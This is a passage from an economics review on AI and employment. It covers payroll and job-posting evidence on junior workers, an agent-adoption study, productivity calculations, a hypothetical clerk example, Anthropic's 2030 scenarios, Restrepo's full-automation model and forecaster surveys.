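Age is only a rough substitute for seniority, so some researchers have looked at job level instead. Frank and colleagues describe a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger, which found that from 2023 junior employment fell at US firms that advertised for specialists to introduce generative AI, relative to firms that did not. Similarly, juniors became a much smaller share of new technical staff at Anthropic. However, across all the firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, junior employment had already stopped rising relative to senior employment in mid-2022. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations declined at similar rates.

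If employment really has diverged between younger and older workers in the same occupation, a single score for that occupation can't capture the difference. A 23-year-old developer and a 45-year-old developer get the same score, so any employment prediction based only on that score will be wrong for at least one of them. Separate scores for junior and senior workers would solve this, but they are hard to calculate because O*NET lists an occupation's tasks without recording which workers do them.

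Autor and Thompson's model has the same gap because it assumes that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks, while many firms start beginners on the easy ones.

### Agents and job advertisements

Most of this evidence concerns chatbots. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate agents, using records from OpenRouter, a service through which customers send requests to more than 400 AI models. The records measure use in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. They counted tokens as agentic if the model's response ended with a call to a tool. By this measure, agents accounted for 8.5% of tokens in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later.

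The records do not show which firms use agents, so Borri and colleagues inferred it from share prices. For each listed company they estimated, over 26 weeks at a time,

weekly share return = α + β × (growth in agent use) + γ × (market return) + error.

Here β is the agentic beta, which is unrelated to the other quantities called β in this literature. Shares in a company with a positive agentic beta tend to beat the market in weeks when agent use grows quickly. Companies with higher betas were later more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings, which is some evidence that the measure works. An increase of one standard deviation in beta was associated with a 1.4 percentage point higher chance of a mention, compared with an average of 5.5%.

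They then matched the companies to 34.8 million job advertisements and calculated

posting growth = 100 × [ln(1 + N₁) − ln(1 + N₀)],

where N₀ is the average number of advertisements a month over the past three months and N₁ the average over the months that follow. A company that goes from 100 a month to 95 scores −5.1.

Companies with a beta one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower job-posting growth over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. To check whether a hidden cause was moving both share prices and hiring, Borri and colleagues fixed each company's beta at its value just before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a version of its programming agent, on 29 September 2025. Before the release, the betas had no significant relationship with posting growth. Over the six months after it, companies with a beta one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower posting growth.

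| Type of job advertised | Posting growth per standard deviation of beta |
|---|---|
| Non-senior | −4.5% |
| Senior | −0.4%* |
| Up to five years' experience | −4.9% |
| Six or more years' experience | +1.5%* |
| Mentions using AI tools | −0.2%* |
| Does not mention AI tools | −5.2% |

\* means the figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The figures are for six months after the release and control for a company's exposure to AI in general.

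This is close to what the model of autonomous AI implies for beginners and experts. Advertised pay did not fall. The usual occupational exposure scores, including the 2023 ratings and Anthropic's observed exposure, did not reliably predict which companies would post fewer jobs.

Agents don't explain some of the details well, though. The estimated fall for production, transport and warehouse jobs (2.8%) is about as large as for office and sales jobs (2.7%), although software agents can't do physical work. The effect is close to zero in high technology, where agents are best suited to the work. A beta estimated from 26 weeks of share prices is also noisy, and it may partly pick out companies that were cutting costs for other reasons.

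In the payroll records, the gap for young workers grew by almost half a point a month from November 2022 to July 2025. It grew slightly more slowly over the next eleven months, while agents' share of OpenRouter traffic rose from 8% to 64%. If agents were already the main cause, the gap should have widened faster. But firms may need longer to reorganise, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical employers.

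Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of headcount. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, loses 100 each year and places one advertisement for each replacement. If it places 5% fewer, it hires 95 people and ends the year with 995, a fall of half a per cent. If only 95 people leave, which is plausible when few firms are hiring, its headcount does not change. Employers can also advertise jobs that they don't intend to fill, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI encourages this by making advertisements easier to write. The matched companies are all publicly listed and placed only 18% of US advertisements, so the study would miss any jobs that moved to small firms.

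### How the frameworks did

The autonomy model best matches the pattern of who gained and who lost, but beginners started to struggle before agents could have caused it. Complementarity matched outcomes well when researchers measured it from how people use AI, but poorly in Canada, where they scored it from the features of occupations. Exposure scores identified the occupations where young workers were affected, but were misleading about older workers in the same occupations. The routine theory gave no reason to expect fewer beginners in programming.

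| What happened | Routine | Exposure | Complementarity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment kept growing | Right | No prediction | Right, but less complementary jobs grew too in Canada | Right |
| Young people lost ground in exposed occupations | Wrong about programmers | Right occupations, no age | Right where use automates, no age | Right about beginners, late on timing |
| Older people in those occupations did not | Right about programmers, not clerks | Wrong if read as job loss | Partly right | Right |
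| Base pay hardly moved | Wrong | No prediction | Possible if effects cancel out | Wrong so far |
| Companies tied to agents advertised fewer non-senior jobs | No prediction | Scores did not predict which companies | Not tested | Right, if share prices identify them |

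## 2024 to 2026: forecasting disruption from more capable systems

Researchers can use employment records to test a framework only after firms have used a technology for some time. Forecasters have to guess how capable AI will become, how widely firms will use it and how much they will save. Published forecasts and scenarios for the United States range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to economic growth of 15% a year by 2030. Many of them still start by multiplying the same few quantities.

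### Acemoglu's multiplication

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to US productivity over ten years, in a paper that appeared in a journal a year later. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting. When a task becomes cheaper, the economy saves the task's share of all costs multiplied by the fall in its cost. If payroll work made up 2% of all costs and became 10% cheaper, the economy would save 0.2%. The recipe is therefore

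productivity gain = share of tasks affected × share of those worth automating × saving per task × labour's share of their cost.

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Acemoglu multiplied 19.9%, 23%, 27% and 57% to get a gain of 0.7% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The 19.9% came from the 2023 exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, which estimated what share of the automatable work was worth the cost of automating. The 27% was an average from early chatbot trials with customer-support workers and writers. Acemoglu then lowered the total a little because many tasks are harder to learn than those in the trials.

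### The same sum with newer inputs

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, replaced the estimate of the saving per task with one from an experiment. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Those with a model earned 81% more base pay per minute because they worked faster. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8%. Merali projected this trend five years ahead and got a productivity gain of 175% per task. He also assumed that every affected task would be worth automating, because AI costs so little compared with a professional's wage.

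The result was a gain of 19.9%, but the calculation wrongly uses a 175% increase in output per hour as the cost saving in Acemoglu's method. A person who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64% less time for the same output, and using that figure gives a gain of 7.2%. Restoring Acemoglu's 23% factor lowers it to 1.7%.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, changed all the inputs. Its middle scenario for 2030 gives about 3%.

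| Inputs | Tasks affected | Share of them done with AI | Saving per task | Labour's share | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Merali, over ten years | 19.9% | 100% | 175% | 57% | 19.9% |
| Merali, using time saved | 19.9% | 100% | 64% | 57% | 7.2% |
| Merali, using time saved and Acemoglu's 23% | 19.9% | 23% | 64% | 57% | 1.7% |
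| Korinek and colleagues, middle scenario for 2030 | 30% | 40% | 0.45* | 60% | 3.2% |
| Korinek and colleagues, starting point in mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 0.30 to 0.45* | 60% | 0.3% to 0.4% |

\* In logarithms. A value of 0.30 means a cost 26% lower, and 0.45 a cost 36% lower.

Acemoglu's estimate of the saving per task has held up best. It is now at the low end of the gains that Korinek and colleagues take from field trials and leading firms, though an estimate from conversations with Claude implies savings of about 80%. His 19.9% for the share of tasks exposed to AI looks too low for a ten-year forecast. By late 2025 people were already using Claude for 14% of work, even with assistance counted at half, and agents can now do parts of many tasks that a chatbot could not. His 23% for the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate has held up worst. It was estimated for image-recognition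 systems that a firm had to build for each purpose, whereas one language model serves thousands of purposes with little preparation.

In Acemoglu's forecast, AI does 4.6% of the economy's tasks after ten years. The mid-2026 starting point implies 1.4% after about two years, nearly a third of his ten-year total. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, so his forecast will probably prove too low. This is only a check on the inputs, though, and the 10% figure for use is a judgement. About 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, but most of them used it for only a few tasks.

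The estimates also depend on which jobs are counted as exposed. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework but counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half its activities. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that the Penn Wharton analysis puts the gain at 1.5% by 2035. They also cite an OECD estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra annual labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to AI.

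Merali's experiment also points to a weakness in forecasts based on how much faster people work with AI. On analytical tasks, the strongest models' unedited answers scored above 6 out of 7. People using a model scored about 4.35 whichever model they used, because they improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. A firm that gave such tasks entirely to a strong model would therefore gain more than the trial suggests. On tasks that needed several steps with outside tools, the gain in speed was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although participants had chatbots with limited tool access, not agents.

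The recipe has a larger limitation as a forecast of disruption, because it gives the same productivity gain whether AI helps a worker or replaces her, and so can't be used to predict who loses.

### One job, three generations of AI

The frameworks in the earlier sections make predictions about workers, and those predictions change in different ways as AI improves. In a hypothetical example, an accounts clerk works 40 hours a week and spends four hours on each of ten tasks.

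| Task | Routine? | Months to learn | First AI that can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to customers about late bills | No | 2 | Chatbot |
| Write up meetings | No | 1 | Chatbot |
| Summarise suppliers' contracts | No | 3 | Chatbot |
| Post entries | Yes | 1 | First agent |
| Match payments to invoices | Yes | 2 | First agent |
| Prepare payroll | Yes | 4 | First agent |
| Fill in standard tax forms | Yes | 5 | First agent |
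| Explain discrepancies | No | 12 | First agent |
| Settle disputes by telephone | No | 3 | Second agent |
| Get missing receipts out of colleagues | No | 1 | Second agent |

The chatbot drafts the text for three tasks so well that the clerk spends only minutes on them. The first agent finishes eight tasks without her, and the second finishes all ten.

For the bottleneck calculation, suppose that a set of accounts requires all ten tasks and sells for $1,000, and that AI costs $2 for each task it does. The clerk needs 40 hours to prepare the set by hand, so a firm could pay her at most $25 an hour. With the chatbot, she needs 28 hours and $6 of AI, so the limit rises to $994 ÷ 28, or $35.50 an hour.

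| Framework | Measure | No AI | Chatbot | Agent does eight | Agent does ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Share of tasks that follow explicit rules | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Exposure | 2023 halving test, with half weight for tasks that need extra software | 0 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Expertise | Average months to learn the remaining tasks | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | No tasks left |
| Bottlenecks | Most a firm could pay her per hour | $25 | $35.50 | $123 | $0.50 |
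| Delegation | Share of tasks AI finishes without her | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The routine score stays the same in every column because it describes the tasks, not the machine. Based on that score, we would expect the clerk to lose the same four tasks each time and become more valuable in the other six, but the chatbot has already taken over three of those six.

The job's exposure score does rise, but it reaches its maximum with the second agent. If tasks that need extra software had full weight, the job would score 0.80 from the start, and the score would be the same for the chatbot as for an agent that does most of the work.

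Under the expertise forecast, pay should rise with the chatbot, which takes over easy tasks, but fall with the first agent, which also takes over the hardest one, explaining discrepancies. The fall depends entirely on which two tasks remain. If the agent could chase receipts but not explain discrepancies, it would still do eight tasks, but the average for the remaining two would be 7.5 months and pay should rise further.

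In the bottleneck calculation, her time becomes more valuable with each task she loses, until she loses the last one. Rivals can then sell a set of accounts for little more than $20, so an hour of her work by hand is worth a fortieth of that, or about 50 cents.

Once eight of the clerk's ten tasks are automated, the expertise framework predicts lower pay, while the bottleneck calculation allows for much higher pay. The two results are compatible because $123 is the most the firm could afford to pay her, and her share of it depends on how many other people are qualified. If anyone can learn her two remaining tasks in three months, she will get little of it. Headcount depends on how many accounts customers order. If they order no more than before, a firm with ten clerks needs seven after the chatbot, two after the first agent and none after the second.

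Delegation is the only measure by which the arrival of agents is decisive, and it jumps from 0% to 80% when they arrive. In the model by Ide and Talamàs, this is also when AI stops helping beginners as an adviser and starts competing with them.

### Two centuries of patents

Economists can go beyond hypothetical examples by studying how earlier technologies changed the demand for different jobs. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Brookings Institution, does this for the United States since the middle of the nineteenth century. The economists used a language model with web search to list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010. They then compared the wording of those tasks with that of patents from the time, much as Kogan and colleagues had done for a shorter period.

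Two numbers then summarise a technology's effect on an occupation: the average exposure of its tasks and how concentrated that exposure is. Higher average exposure reduces demand for the occupation. For a given average, demand holds up better if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can move their time to the others. Automatic switching replaced nearly everything a telephone operator did, whereas software that files an economist's expenses leaves more time for economics. The chatbot's effect on the clerk is concentrated in three tasks, so she can spend more time on the others, but an agent that does all ten leaves her no other tasks.

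The historical data fit this pattern from 1900 onwards. Technology raised relative demand for occupations with more education, higher pay and more women. Patents related to manual tasks were associated with falling employment throughout the period. Patents related to cognitive tasks were associated with rising employment before the computer age and falling employment after the 1960s. Patents related to interpersonal tasks had no systematic link to employment. Job polarization is also older than the routine theory implies. It intensified after 1980, but Schmidt and colleagues find signs of it by the mid-twentieth century and perhaps earlier, so computers cannot have started it.

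They forecast that AI would reverse the long trend, shifting relative demand towards occupations with lower pay, less education and more men. The reason is that AI replaces cognitive work as machines once replaced manual work.

The forecast assumes that AI will mainly automate cognitive tasks that don't need much experience. That matches the payroll evidence, in which young workers in exposed jobs lost ground and older ones did not, but two centuries of patents can't establish what AI will automate. If agents also learn tasks that take people ten years to master, the losses would extend to higher-paid workers. If firms keep experienced people to supervise agents, the best-paid office jobs could grow even as mid-paid ones shrink. History is also a poor guide to how the effects will vary by age. In earlier waves of technology, the youngest workers already in an occupation gained most from being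 able to switch between tasks, but this has not happened for young programmers since 2022.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic extend this approach by including workers who have to find new jobs. They divide the workforce into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of American workers, and everyone else. In their model, AI affects only the first group. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the cheaper cognitive work becomes, the more the economy needs other kinds of work.

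Each scenario consists mainly of five assumptions, shown in the first five rows of the table. The other rows are results for the start of 2030, and "without AI" refers to an economy that grows at 2% a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost per task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
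| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **GDP, compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **GDP growth in the last year** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Labour's share of income (60% today)** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Cognitive workers' pay, compared with no AI** | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| **Other workers' pay, compared with no AI** | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
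| **Unemployment among cognitive workers** | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| **Unemployment among all workers** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI does 30% × 40%, or 12%, of the tasks that people used to do. Three-quarters of this, or 9% of tasks, replaces workers. New tasks make up for a quarter of that loss, leaving people with about 7% fewer tasks. Some cognitive workers therefore have to become electricians or nurses, and the model assumes that this takes longer than past job changes.

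GDP rises by far more than the 3% gain in productivity because firms also invest more. How much of the gain reaches workers depends on how fast firms can invest. If firms could build all the data centres they wanted at an unchanged cost of capital, the average wage in this scenario would be 5.5% higher than without AI. Under Korinek and colleagues' assumption that capital becomes more expensive as firms compete for it, the wage gain is 1.9%, before a small addition from faster research. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

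In this model, a worker's prospects depend on whether the job is cognitive, not on whether it is routine, so a data entry clerk and a lawyer face the same shock. This makes the model easy to follow but leaves out much of what the payroll records and Autor and Thompson's work showed, because everyone in a group earns the same wage and workers don't differ by age or expertise. A displaced accountant who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage on the first day. The model also assumes that robots make no progress, which protects 38% of workers and is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030.

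Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that the economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about which parts were implausible. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one thought AI might speed up research much more than the model allows. In the model, better AI doesn't make automation faster, so the model can't produce the runaway growth that some researchers expect. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the idea that AI will matter a great deal, though the paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios.

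Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults for their own assumptions in August 2026. The median answers imply that GDP would be about 10% higher by 2030 than without AI, a little above the substantial scenario. Respondents disagreed widely. About 30% expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, and 49% expected it to cut the time by half or more.

### Two futures for expertise

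Autor and Thompson describe two possible futures without estimating numbers. In one, AI destroys the value of much existing expertise, but people develop new kinds that nobody can yet imagine. About 60% of American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Autor and Thompson call the idea that there is only so much new expertise to master the "lump of expertise fallacy". But the transition is difficult. Displaced factory workers seldom became programmers, and in the Industrial Revolution working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising.

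In the second future, machines do everything better and more cheaply than people, and human labour is no longer scarce. Beachfront land and social status would still be scarce, but most people would have nothing to sell. Total output would be enormous, but Autor and Thompson worry about who would own it and whether democracy could survive when most voters no longer contribute to production. They propose, among other things, giving everyone a stake in productive assets from birth, which would be useful in either future.

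They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs much like today's, and less sure about 2040 and 2050. Their evidence that jobs will stay similar comes from historical periods when each machine did a narrow range of things. New kinds of work kept people employed because machines couldn't do that work. An agent that learns from examples might learn a new occupation almost as soon as it appears, which would weaken this evidence considerably.

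In the nearer term, they predict that AI will take the inexpert tasks from senior software engineers, whose pay should rise, and the expert tasks from junior ones, whose entry-level pay should fall. Junior employment might grow as people without deep technical skills enter the field. In the payroll records so far, young people have instead lost jobs in exposed occupations, and their starting pay has not clearly fallen. One likely reason is that a firm can give the easier work to an agent or a senior engineer, so lower entry requirements don't create entry-level jobs.

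### When machines can do every task

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what would happen to wages in the limit where AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, from supplementary work. A shortage of bottleneck work would eventually hold back everything else, while the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work.

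As computing power expands, firms automate all the bottleneck work. A person can then contribute only by saving some computing power, and output becomes a simple sum:

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the computing power in use, H is the amount it would take to reproduce everything people do, and A is what one unit of computing power can produce. A worker whose job would take h units to reproduce earns A × h.

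Suppose that reproducing everyone's work would take 100 units of computing power. With 100 units in use, workers earn half of all income. With 900 they earn 10%, and with 9,900 they earn 1%. Their wages are the same in all three cases, and all the growth in output goes to the owners of the computers.

Restrepo also finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as before. They could always work with one another without the computers, so competition can't push their total pay below what they would produce that way. This holds only if people don't need anything that data centres also use, such as land and electricity. It also applies only to total pay, so some individuals could earn much less. The imaginary clerk, whose whole week costs $20 to reproduce, would earn 50 cents an hour, while someone whose work takes a lot of computing power to copy could be paid very well.

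Much of today's work might never be automated. Restrepo, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggests that computing power may go instead to problems that matter more for future growth, such as reducing existential risks. People who do the work that isn't automated would keep their jobs, but their pay could not rise above the cost of having AI do it, because firms would then automate it. Steady employment in an occupation would therefore not show that its workers were sharing in growth.

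The result assumes that computing power becomes abundant and that no bottleneck work stays with people because of law, customers' preferences or physical difficulty. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the predictions striking ones about a world that has both such AI and abundant computing resources. That world could be a long way off.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes the assumption about physical work. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find effortless, such as walking or picking up a cup, often need far more computing power than mathematics does. If some physical tasks are both essential and very costly to automate, people will do them for a long time, or permanently if computing power stops growing, and labour will keep a positive share of income. The paper puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations a second in 2025.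 If matching one worker took 10¹⁵ operations a second, that capacity could replace ten million people, less than a tenth of the American workforce. Computing power is growing quickly, so this constraint delays the limit more than it refutes it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026) argues that AI makes work cheap to produce but that people still have to verify it, so the cost of human verification, rather than automation, limits growth. People would therefore still be needed to direct work, check it and bear legal liability for it. The argument about liability is a good one, because a law can require a responsible person however capable AI becomes. The argument about checking is weaker. In Merali's experiment, people made the best models' work worse, and one of the firms that Anthropic interviewed had already given an agent the job of checking documents. If AI also becomes better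 than people at checking, human verification will last only where rules or customers require it.

The hosts of the podcast empiricrafting accept that computing power would automate the bottlenecks but expect work with social or physical constraints to keep labour's share of income above zero for centuries. This is consistent with Restrepo's result, because a share that tends to zero may take a very long time to get there. His model is more useful for showing which way wages and income shares would move than for predicting when.

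### What economists and forecasters expect

In March 2026, Karger and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities published a survey of economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with very accurate records and members of the public. The survey described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people.

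On average, economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% probability. Yet the median forecast in every group was for economic growth of 2.5% a year, slightly above the 2.0% that official and private forecasters usually assume. The economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses and infrastructure shortages as reasons for their modest growth forecasts.

Even if AI progress is rapid, economists expect economic growth of about 3.5% a year by 2050. They expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing about half of the fall, or roughly ten million lost jobs. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth passes 15% as early as 2030, even though AI does less than half of cognitive work and no physical work.

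The gap is too large for differences in technology to explain. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about 2050 mainly because they expect highly capable AI to affect the economy differently, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive, so better tests of AI systems would not settle the argument by themselves. The economists may be right that firms, laws and shortages will slow AI's economic effects, or they may have extrapolated from technologies that never came close to doing most human work. We can't tell which from the survey.

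### Forecasts that events can already check

Few forecasts are old enough to check, and most of the bold ones are for 2030. Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates are an exception, since they suggested that computerisation might take a decade or two. They gave bookkeeping clerks' work a 98% probability of being computerised, but the United States still had 1.5 million of these clerks in 2025. Agents can now do much of a clerk's work, so the estimate has been more accurate about technology than about jobs.

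A 2017 McKinsey report, cited by Schmidt and colleagues, estimated that technology could eliminate between 400 million and 800 million jobs worldwide by 2030. Even the lower figure is more than a tenth of the world's jobs. McKinsey was counting people who would have to find other work, and it expected many of them to succeed, so its estimate is compatible with the continued growth of total employment in the United States and Canada.

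Karger and colleagues also cite a 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Of the three Anthropic scenarios, only the extreme one reaches that range, with 11.9% at the start of 2030. Amodei's forecast could still come true, but apart from the losses among young workers, nothing in the employment records up to mid-2026 resembles the start of such a rise.

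AI capabilities have advanced faster than jobs have changed. Agents in late 2026 often finish programming tasks that take a person a day, so the programming part of the survey's slow scenario is close to coming true more than three years early.

The three Anthropic scenarios will take longer to tell apart, because they start from the same point in mid-2026 and almost all the difference between them appears after 2027. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says that the next year or two will show how quickly capabilities improve, how fast firms adopt them and how much those firms gain. Economic shocks unrelated to AI could hide the difference between the scenarios for longer.
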